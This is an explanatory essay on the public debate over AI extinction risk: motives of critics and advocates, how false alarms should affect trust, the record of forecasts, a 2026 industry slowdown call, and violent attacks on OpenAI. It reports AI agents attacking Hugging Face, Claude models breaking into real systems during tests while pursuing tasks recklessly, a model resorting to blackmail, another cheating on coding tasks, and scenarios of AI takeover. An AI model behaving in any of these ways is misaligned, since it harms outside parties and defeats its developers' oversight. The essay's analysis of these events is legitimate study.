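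Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has made a technical argument as well. He thinks that language models don't understand the physical world and can't plan properly, so fear of them taking over is premature. In October 2023 he also accused his rivals Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to suit the firms they are supposed to restrain. Meta was then giving its models away for others to build on, and a licensing system would have threatened that strategy. The strength of his technical argument depends on the evidence about what AI systems can do, not on who employed him.

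### AI ethics researchers and the distraction charge

A very different group of critics thinks that talk of extinction helps AI companies. Nine days after the six-month letter, Timnit Gebru, Bender and two co-authors published a reply objecting that it dwelt on imaginary future minds and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power in a few hands. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later argued, in a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, that the ambition to build superintelligence and the fear of it both grew out of one family of ideologies with roots in eugenics, an argument that resembles Andreessen's charge of a cult.

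These critics claim that warnings of extinction make AI companies look good, because only a very impressive machine could end the world. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, named this kind of criticism "criti-hype" in 2021. The suspicion is fair when a chief executive calls a product dangerous and then sells it.

The other claim is that fear of extinction uses up the limited attention of the public and politicians. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk,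 described its present effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The researchers then asked them how worried they were about various dangers.

Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The result is more convincing because participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms to begin with, so that concern had plenty of room to fall.

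This is good evidence against the claim that warnings of extinction distract the public, at least in the short run. It doesn't settle whether they distract institutions, because a reader can worry about two things at once, but a Senate committee has limited hearings and a foundation has a limited budget. An experiment with headlines can't show whether Congress would have passed a privacy law if senators had heard less about extinction. The ethics researchers also have a stake in that question, because they compete with AI safety researchers for grants and lawmakers' attention.

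### Critics close to the AI safety movement

Some critics from inside or close to the movement accuse it of causing what it fears. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, the writer Ben Landau-Taylor (2025) recalls asking two of its leaders in 2013, including the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Yudkowsky's organisation), why they expected a campaign about AI risk to help when it might inspire people to build AI faster. He says both accepted that this could happen, and neither gave him a reason to think the benefits would outweigh the harm. He apologises for using the word "doomers" but explains that no other short name for the group has caught on.

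According to Landau-Taylor, Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference, and months later both helped found OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of work on AI risk, directed $30 million to OpenAI. He adds that from 2015 to 2022, leaders of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited money, helped the AI companies recruit.

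He expects the same from governments. If campaigners persuade Washington that AI will decide the future of humanity, he argues, officials will pay the armed forces to develop it. He also sees no reason to expect wiser decisions after a delay, since American institutions may be getting worse and a pause could leave superintelligence to a less competent government.

The history shows that the movement helped to start the leading companies, but not how much later they would have appeared without it. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind every leading chatbot, in 2017, and they were working on translation. The prediction about governments has partly come true. Trump has accepted that AI is decisive and has rejected the warning that came with it, which is roughly what Landau-Taylor feared. None of this makes the advocates alarmists, though. If the danger is real and their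 campaign made it worse, their judgement about strategy was poor, and their belief was still correct. (He doubts the belief as well, because he sees no sound basis for predicting when superintelligence will arrive.)

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei urged readers to "avoid doomerism", by which he meant thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way as well as believing that doom is inevitable. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices had risen to the top and demanded extreme actions without the evidence to justify them, which made a backlash inevitable. Amodei's company had by then spent years warning about the same risks, so he had a reason to distinguish himself from the people he was describing, but eight months later the president of the United States grouped him with them.

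### When a motive counts as evidence

Nearly all these groups accuse someone else of having something to gain. How much the accusation matters depends on how much the listener is relying on the accused person's word.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and then hears an expert say that it is. If the expert would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it was false, the statement is nine times more likely if AI is dangerous. The odds rise from 1:4 to 9:4, so the listener should put the chance at about 69%. But if the expert makes money from the claim and would say it 90% of the time whether or not it was true, the listener's estimate should stay at 20%.

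It does not fall below 20%. A speaker's interest can cancel the value of their testimony, but it can't turn the testimony into evidence for the opposite conclusion unless the speaker would be more likely to give the warning if it were false. It also has no effect on evidence that listeners can examine for themselves, such as the record of the attack on Hugging Face. A critic who points to a salary to dismiss that kind of evidence is only attacking the person. A statement that damages the speaker's own interests deserves extra weight, which is why American courts admit some second-hand statements of this kind.

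Andreessen brought the argument from motive into the debate in June 2023, using an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers benefited because the laws shut their legal competitors. Andreessen cast people sincerely worried about AI as the Baptists. He said the bootleggers were chief executives who wanted the government to protect their "cartel" from startups and free software.

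Companies do sometimes want to be regulated. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, supported the 2009 law that let the US Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Its rivals called the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would help Philip Morris keep its market lead. They may have been right about the motive, but cigarettes were still killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year, and it would have been a bad mistake to infer from the company's support that smoking was safe.

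Anthropic is open to the same suspicion. In June 2026 Amodei called for binding rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory technical testing of frontier models. A rich company can afford such tests more easily than a new one. But California's SB 53, which he says Anthropic supported, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so small competitors escape them. The charge of capture is therefore worth making against particular provisions, by asking who would have to pay for them. It doesn't fit PauseAI or Sanders, since they would stop the leading companies first.

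Critics of the campaigners point to donors instead. Landau-Taylor reports that Open Philanthropy directed about $15 million to AI policy organisations in 2024, and that in 2023 it gave $10.5 million for work on AI governance to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the government. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister. These ties are a good reason to ask for disclosure. They are weaker evidence that anyone holds an opinion because of the money, since a donor who cares about AI risk will naturally fund people who already worry about it. But if ten organisations with the same funder agree, their agreement should persuade a listener less than if they had reached the same view independently.

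The people who use the labels have at least as much to gain. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend without limit on elections but can't give money to candidates), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Its leaders said at the launch that a vast force was trying to slow AI down. Their first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator whose bill required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to pause development. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

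By the test above, a voter should give little weight to Leading the Future's assurance that safety rules would hurt American workers, or to Huang's that the risks are overblown, because both would probably say these things even if they were false. The test doesn't count against their arguments about China and the harms of delay, which anyone can assess without trusting the speaker.

### The slowdown call of September 2026

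Within a single week in 2026, it became much harder for critics to say that the people who wanted to stop or slow AI were outsiders.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were racing towards superintelligence that could improve itself and were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that more than 100 million people had seen his posts by the next day. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

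Coxon expected people to question his motives, and wrote in the same post that this was "not a marketing stunt". He had worked at Anthropic for four months, and told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he gained nothing from a higher valuation of the company. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but accusing it of recklessness is an unlikely way to raise the value of its shares, unless fear is good advertising. He also told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but was worried that it would. A suspicious reader could take that as a favour to his former employer, though it could also be an honest account.

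Four days later, Dario Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower progress. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was that a group of agents as badly behaved as those that had attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

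The essay sets out a three-part plan. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the sort of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei insisted that pacing did not mean halting model training. He thought a pause had made "little sense" in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He noted that earlier warnings had led people to accuse Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

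Altman agreed that weekend. He wrote that pacing would be worth its drawbacks and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", though he wanted the government's help with international coordination. Hassabis also backed the call, and ABC News counts Musk among the executives asking for more government oversight. The leaders of four fiercely competing companies had publicly accepted much of what campaigners had been saying since 2023, although none of them asked for a pause.

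Sacks, who by then chaired the president's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. They were the frontier, he wrote, so the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". But he rejected their requests to the government. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him telling the companies to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel". Sacks also opposed an official approval process because he thought product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause, already gave them enough reason to be careful.

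This argument is more serious than the label attached to it. An agreement among competitors to slow down could raise prices and keep others out, and Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". But Sacks's alternative has a gap. Companies that would fall behind if they slowed down alone would have to agree to do it together, and competition law may forbid that. This is why they wanted the waiver. Liability works well for a faulty car but badly for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, because the company can't pay the damages.

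On Monday 14 September, Trump posted that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX". In other posts he called himself the "Hoax Buster" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and intelligent president. He also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, and said that only China was happy about it. China might well welcome an American slowdown, but that is not evidence that it arranged the campaign. Amodei is especially unlikely to be part of such a plot, since he wants to keep strict controls on chip exports to China.

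Trump's posts also contradict Sacks's explanation that the executives wanted a cartel, which implies the rules would make them richer. Trump criticised their business sense, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". If he was right about the effect of the rules, the executives were speaking against their own interests and deserved more belief.

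Trump phoned Huang that day while Huang was recording a podcast, and ABC News reports that the two agreed on speakerphone that there was excessive alarmism about AI. Sacks said in an interview, "I think this is becoming a panic", which CBS News interpreted as a suggestion that the fears were overblown (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026) reports that by 16 September Sacks had also suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated".

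The timing is the best evidence for that suggestion. A resignation, public support from colleagues and a long essay by the chief executive came within five days. But the attack on Hugging Face had given everyone involved the same reason to speak, and a dramatic resignation often prompts others to say what they already think. To show that someone orchestrated it, Sacks would need a message or a witness. He would also have to explain why a participant in a marketing plan gave up his shares.

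Some critics who took the danger of AI seriously also distrusted the executives. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group known for campaigns against surveillance, issued a statement on the same Monday titled *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). Its director, Evan Greer, said that nobody could really trust anything "these self-interested billionaires" said, but that people should believe them about the danger. Greer wanted strict regulation that would protect open source models without entrenching the largest companies. Greer used the argument from motive correctly, discounting the executives' opinion about which rules to write, where they had something to gain, without treating their interest as proof that the danger was invented. However, Fight for the Future wrongly reported that the executives were calling for a "pause", which Amodei had explicitly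 ruled out.

### From fanaticism to self-interest

In 2023, critics mainly treated the people who wanted to stop AI as fanatics. They called Yudkowsky a prophet of doom, his readers a cult, and PauseAI's members Luddites. Those labels don't suit a chief executive whose company is spending billions on AI and preparing to sell shares to the public, as both Anthropic and OpenAI were in September 2026. Critics therefore relied more on the other half of Andreessen's 2023 argument, accusing the executives of wanting a cartel or of staging a panic.

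Status therefore only partly protected the speakers. Critics could not easily say that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis did not understand AI, and the most prominent attacks concerned their honesty or motives instead. A junior researcher or a protester has less to gain from giving a warning, but also less authority. Coxon fell between these two groups. He had seen the technology from the inside and had given up money, but Sacks still treated him as part of a plot.

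The executives' status did get them into the White House. On 29 September, fifteen days after the "HOAX" post, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "Super Intelligence". It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Amodei, Musk, Huang, Brockman and the heads of Google and Meta attended the meeting, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

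Trump described the accord as "almost like a constitution" and said it was morally binding, but Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, points out that it creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The executives had asked for outside evaluators and for help with slowing down, but the accord only encourages outside evaluation and has no means of enforcing a slowdown. Still, presidents don't usually sign safety agreements about dangers they think are invented, so the accord suggests that the "hoax" label was partly a way of rejecting regulation.

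In late November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also repeated that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not get there first and he believed companies could build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to think otherwise.

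That position separates Amodei from the people he called doomers in January, but it has not satisfied people more worried than he is. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI safety closely, went through the proposals one by one on 2 December in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He complained that Amodei always feels obliged to begin with AI's great potential, and asserts without really arguing for it that things will turn out well if everyone does their job.

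## The charge of alarmism and the record of warnings

People who call AI safety advocates alarmist often point to the advocates' track record. At a New York Times conference in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said that the advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended. How much this should count against the advocates depends on what they predicted and how confidently, since a warning can be justified even if the harm is unlikely ever to happen.

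### When a warning is worth giving

A warning is justified when the probability of the harm, multiplied by its size, is greater than the cost of acting. Meteorologists use this rule for storms, and *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies it to Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers each give up an hour's work at $10 an hour to run up the hill, they lose $60. If they stay at home and there is a wolf, they lose three sheep worth $600 in total. Running is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of a wolf is above 60/600, or 10%. A boy who shouts each time the chance is just over 10% is doing his job properly, even though he will be wrong about nine times out of ten. Aesop's villagers stopped responding to him after two or three false alarms.

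The rule is harder to apply to AI, partly because running up the hill saves all the sheep, while a precaution against AI may prevent only some of the expected harm. A pause that cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 8%, for example, would prevent only a fifth of it. The risk would have to be five times as high to justify that pause as to justify an equally burdensome precaution that prevented all the harm. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is also far less burdensome than a long pause, so the same estimate of the risk might justify the tests but not the pause.

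Acting on a false alarm can do great damage. The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* blames half a century of opposition to nuclear power for much of the world's continued use of fossil fuels. The article is mainly about the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought AI risk to a wide audience. In a 2023 podcast, Bostrom worried that fear of AI could turn into a "social stampede" and end in an outright ban. According to the headline, doomers are admitting they have gone too far, but Bostrom also said people were still slightly less concerned than they should be.

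People who give warnings and those who hear them may also disagree about the stakes. A commenter on *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* imagines a shepherd for whom a wolf is a hundred times as bad as a warning, while for his neighbours it is only about ten times as bad. He can be right to keep shouting after they have good reason to stop coming. An advocate who counts every future generation among the victims of extinction could be in the same position with voters who count only people alive today.

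Since audiences punish false alarms, forecasters may do better to warn less often. In Roulston and Smith's simplest model, forecasts of every probability are equally common, and the share of people who respond to a warning equals the forecaster's threshold for issuing one, so 30% respond to a forecaster who warns only when the probability is above 30%. When precautions are very cheap, the best threshold in this model is about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather. But when confident forecasts are rare and the public is very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduces losses by less than 5%, because the forecaster hardly ever warns anyone. By analogy, an AI expert who stays silent until they are nearly sure may keep their credibility but rarely get to issue a warning.

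### How much trust a false alarm should cost

Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a belief in the light of evidence, can show how much a false alarm should count against the person who raised it. Suppose a warner puts the risk of some harm this year at 10%. An observer thinks the warner is equally likely to be reliable, in which case the risk is 10%, or alarmist, in which case it is only 1%. The harm does not occur. The chance of that was 90% if the warner was reliable and 99% if they were alarmist. The observer's belief that the warner is reliable should therefore fall from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%.

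If the warner had said 90%, the same quiet year would lower the belief to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.99), or about 9%. If the harm did occur after the 10% warning, the belief would rise to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%. Ten separate 10% warnings, each followed by a quiet year, would lower the belief to about 28%, and about 24 would lower it as much as a single failed warning of 90%.

Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* makes a similar calculation for small risks and adds that some dangers grow. In its example, a doctor warns a patient not to take 100 mg of an untested drug, then 250 mg, then 500 mg. The patient survives all three doses, stops listening, and dies after taking 1,000 mg. The doctor's earlier warnings were not failed predictions, because each dose was a new and larger risk. AI is similar because each generation of models is more capable than the last.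 However, the article's premise is only that AI will eventually be able to do things like hack important systems or help terrorists, and many people who accept this still doubt that AI will cause human extinction.

The calculation also requires the audience to hear the number. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, villagers ignore a boy who keeps reporting a 5% chance of a wolf, and eventually a wolf eats them. One commenter points out that if the boy instead simply shouted "wolf" whenever the chance was above 5%, people would reasonably learn to ignore him, as they ignore oversensitive car alarms.

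The example also assumes that there are only two kinds of warner, that the warning has a deadline, that everyone can see whether the harm occurred, and that nobody prevented it. The last assumption was false for the Y2K bug. Programmers spent years repairing software that stored the year as two digits, and when very little broke on 1 January 2000, many people concluded that there had never been a problem.

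The example fits warnings of extinction badly because nobody would be left to learn from the harm. In the example, a rare jump in trust to 91% balances, on average, the small losses after quiet years. Extinction would prevent that jump, so a person who correctly put the risk at 10% a year would lose a little credibility in every year that anyone was around to judge them. People will therefore always see a record of false alarms, whether or not the warnings were sound. That record still counts heavily against anyone who confidently predicted extinction by a date that has passed. To judge more modest warnings, people have to look at smaller failures that they can survive and study.

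### What false alarms do to real audiences

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested whether people stop trusting a source after repeated false alarms. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), the participants were 354 psychology students, who each ran an imaginary company that had to keep a town's roads free of ice. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and not salting cost $5,000 if the temperature fell below freezing, so they should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was over 20%. Some participants received advice from a computer, and the researchers varied how often it gave false alarms.

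At the normal false-alarm level, 29 of the computer's 45 recommendations to salt (64%) were false alarms. Students who instead received 56 recommendations, 38 of them (68%) false, trusted the warnings less, followed the advice less often and earned less. LeClerc and Joslyn called the effect moderate. A slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference, and a very low rate made decisions worse, presumably because more freezing nights then came without a warning. Showing students the probability of freezing helped more than reducing false alarms did. But the students faced a small, familiar danger and soon learned whether each warning had been right, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI.

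False alarms can matter more outside the laboratory. Economists who compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. However, *Crying Wolf*, from the Australian research centre Bushfire CRC, describes "warning fatigue" as conventional wisdom that people take for granted. Mackie (2023) writes in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* that people who understand why a single false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning, but that they respond less over time to hazards that produce a high proportion of false alarms.

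An institution can lose more trust by failing to warn than by raising a false alarm. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* compares several volcanic crises. In 1976 the authorities evacuated the area around La Soufrière in Guadeloupe, and later reviews judged the decision justified although the feared eruption never came. The failure to evacuate people before Nevado del Ruiz erupted in Colombia in 1985, killing about 23,000, has drawn lasting criticism.

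Some people withhold warnings because they fear looking foolish. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants. In one, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance of a virus that would kill millions unless the government spent $10 billion on a vaccine. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their likelihood of warning society at 4.56 if they had to do it publicly and 5.25 if they could do it anonymously. In another study, 500 AI researchers worried more about criticism for warning of an unlikely catastrophe from AI than for warning of a likely but smaller harm. They seem to have been right to worry, since even judges and lawyers rated a warning as less justifiable when the harm had not occurred.

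Experts who fear seeming alarmist can understate a danger. Sceptics have accused climate scientists of alarmism for decades, but Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue in *Climate change prediction* that these scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Their examples include predictions about Arctic ozone loss and the possible disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet. Brysse and colleagues suggest that scientific norms such as restraint and dispassion are partly responsible, since a scientist may demand more evidence for a frightening result than for a mild one.

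The same bias could affect AI researchers who write for other scientists or value a reputation for restraint. It is less likely to affect campaign groups, which have a reason to exaggerate because frightening claims attract donors and journalists. The climate record therefore doesn't show that warnings about AI are too mild.

### The record of warnings about AI

To judge how accurate a warning was, people need to know what was supposed to happen and by when, and preferably how likely the warner thought it was. Very few famous warnings about AI meet this standard.

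Critics often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. With hindsight, OpenAI was more cautious than it needed to be. But it warned of misinformation rather than human extinction and gave no probability, so this was at most a mild false alarm.

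The March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause isn't a failed prediction either. The leading labs ignored it and the six months passed without a catastrophe, but the signatories hadn't predicted one for that period. Someone who took them to imply a 1% or 2% risk of catastrophe in those months should barely change their opinion of the signatories.

Critics have a better case against some of advocates' proposed regulatory thresholds. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, recommended strict rules for models trained with as few as 10^23 operations. Developers would have had to commit to withdrawing any such model they could not prove "absolutely trustworthy". Meta had already released a model above that level, and no disaster followed. Asking for a rule is different from predicting disaster without it, but proposed rules that turn out to be unnecessary make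 the next proposal easier to dismiss.

The clearest failure dates from 1999, when Yudkowsky, then about 20, expected that advanced nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and would wipe out humanity by default. He has since rejected much of what he wrote at that age. Still, this was a fairly confident, dated prediction of disaster, the kind that should most reduce trust in the person who made it when it fails.

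Yudkowsky did better in early 2022, when he gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Paul Christiano, a less pessimistic safety researcher, gave 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky had given this result at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so an observer who had trusted them equally should then have favoured Yudkowsky by about two to one. This applies only to their judgement of how fast AI would improve, because a gold medal in mathematics is little evidence of whether AI will kill anyone.

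*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is much more specific. In it, AI automates programming in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year, and in one of the two endings it kills nearly everyone by 2030. Kokotajlo's best guess was somewhat later than the scenario even at publication, and by November 2025 it had moved to around 2030. In December 2025, the team added a disclaimer that their forecast relied substantially on intuition. Moving a date back when the evidence changes is good forecasting, and by December 2026 the most important dates had not yet arrived. But the team put 2027 in the title, so many readers will judge them by what happens that year, whatever their best guesses were.

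### The record of reassurances

Some sceptics' forecasts failed quickly. In January 2022 LeCun said that a model trained only on text, even a future "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were explaining this correctly. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks fears of extinction are overblown, bet that no AI would get As on five out of six of his exams before 2029. GPT-4 got an A on one of them that March. Forecasters with no particular stake in the debate also underestimated progress. A group commissioned by the statistician Jacob Steinhardt in 2021 predicted that the best AI would solve about 13% of a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, but it solved 50%.

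These forecasts were about AI's abilities, and someone can underestimate those and still be right that AI is safe. But many reassurances depended on progress being slow. *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), reports that sceptics frequently argued that superintelligence was hundreds or even thousands of years away, so working on its dangers was a waste of resources. The survey is openly hostile to the sceptics and classifies their arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved". The forecast could still prove right, but it was a poor reason to postpone safety research, which could also take a long time.

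The incidents of 2026 are better evidence about how AI behaves. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. This fits advocates' long-standing warning that capable agents would pursue goals in ways their developers didn't intend. Many advocates also expect dangerous AI to hide what it is doing, but Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to do so in these four cases.

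The incidents are also consistent with the sceptics' argument that there will be checkpoints at which people can intervene. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as one of three common arguments against worrying about extinction. In 2026 AI systems failed in ways that fell far short of catastrophe, and people noticed. But the argument also depends on people responding adequately, and so far the main response from the White House has been a voluntary accord.

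| Claim | Deadline or test | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1999: nanotechnology probably arrives and by default kills everyone | 2010 | Wrong |
| OpenAI, 2019: people might misuse GPT-2 | None | Too vague to score |
| Six-month letter, 2023 | No prediction | Nothing to score |
| Yudkowsky, 2022: at least a 16% chance of AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | End of 2025 | It happened |
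| *AI 2027*, 2025: superintelligence | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Amodei, 2026: badly behaved agents might be able to take over the internet | 6 to 12 months | Not yet due |
| LeCun, 2022: text alone can't teach a model that objects move with a table | Any text-trained model | Wrong |
| Caplan, 2023: no AI gets A grades on five of six exams | January 2029 | Almost certainly wrong |
| Various sceptics: superintelligence is hundreds of years away | Hundreds of years | Not yet due |

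The table shows that the charge "they have always been wrong" is false of people who warn about AI, and that some of the people reassuring the public have also been badly wrong. It is too short, and its choice of claims too uneven, to show which side forecasts better overall.

### Whether anyone can test a claim about extinction

In April 2023 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of media coverage of technology, asked in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* whether doomers would admit they were wrong if no catastrophe occurred. She thought not, and compared them to doomsday cultists. If nothing could persuade them that they were mistaken, their confidence would be weak evidence that they were right.

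In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) turn this complaint into a careful argument. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, so they have an interest in the answer. They criticise *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The book argues that AIs trained by anything like current methods will develop alien goals and, once they are powerful enough, will kill everyone in pursuit of those goals. Barnett and colleagues accept that demanding a hostile superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable. But they think a theory of how training shapes an AI's goals should also predict something about today's models. If it makes predictions only about superintelligence, they argue, it is "functionally unfalsifiable".

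Yudkowsky and Soares offer evidence from existing models, including one that resorted to blackmail and another that regularly cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare and looks human, because people also blackmail and cheat. However, Barnett and colleagues' own theory is no easier to test than Yudkowsky and Soares's. Humans have done everything from baking cookies for colleagues to committing genocide, so almost anything an AI did would be consistent with "human drives".

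They also argue that suspecting a friendly AI of hidden malice is like suspecting that a colleague's homemade cookies are poisoned, which is possible but implausible without specific evidence. The comparison is weak because people trust their colleagues after long experience of how humans behave, and they have no comparable experience of AIs more capable than themselves.

The main reply to the complaint is that nobody can safely run the decisive test. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the time before an AI can kill everyone, when engineers can try out their ideas, from the time after, when those ideas have to work on the first try. Barnett and colleagues doubt the change will be so sudden. They expect AIs to spend a long time in a position like Microsoft's, hard to shut down but unable to take over the world, while people find and fix problems. They note that language models became much more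 controllable in this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

The two sides disagree about whether methods that control weaker systems will keep working on stronger ones, and researchers can test that gradually. If each new generation of models broke fewer rules, even when nothing indicated that they were being monitored, Yudkowsky's view would become less likely. The break-ins of 2026 are some evidence for his view.

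The claim that superintelligence will be safe is as hard to test as the claim that it won't be, and either could still be true. But the difficulty of testing them should limit anyone's confidence. Saying that extinction is almost certain requires a theory that has made many successful predictions, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't have one. An estimate of 5% or 10% needs much less support because it leaves plenty of room for error.

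Setting a date makes even an extinction claim partly testable. In 2017 Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid first because Yudkowsky could not collect if the world had ended.

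## How attacks on AI companies made "extremist" a security label

In the AI debate, "extremist" took on its security sense, which implies violence, mainly after OpenAI locked down its offices over a threat in November 2025 and someone attacked its chief executive's home in April 2026.

### From the lockdown to the sit-in

In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. According to the Fortune article *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), callers had warned police that Sam Kirchner, a 27-year-old cofounder of Stop AI, was threatening to go to several of the company's offices and "murder people". Kirchner had disappeared after allegedly assaulting Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders, during a dispute in which Kirchner reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He was still missing the following April.

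At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. The authorities accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and allege that within an hour he had gone to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair, and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that police say they found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document on him. In the document he allegedly threatened Altman, discussed "our impending extinction", and wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he "must lead by example".

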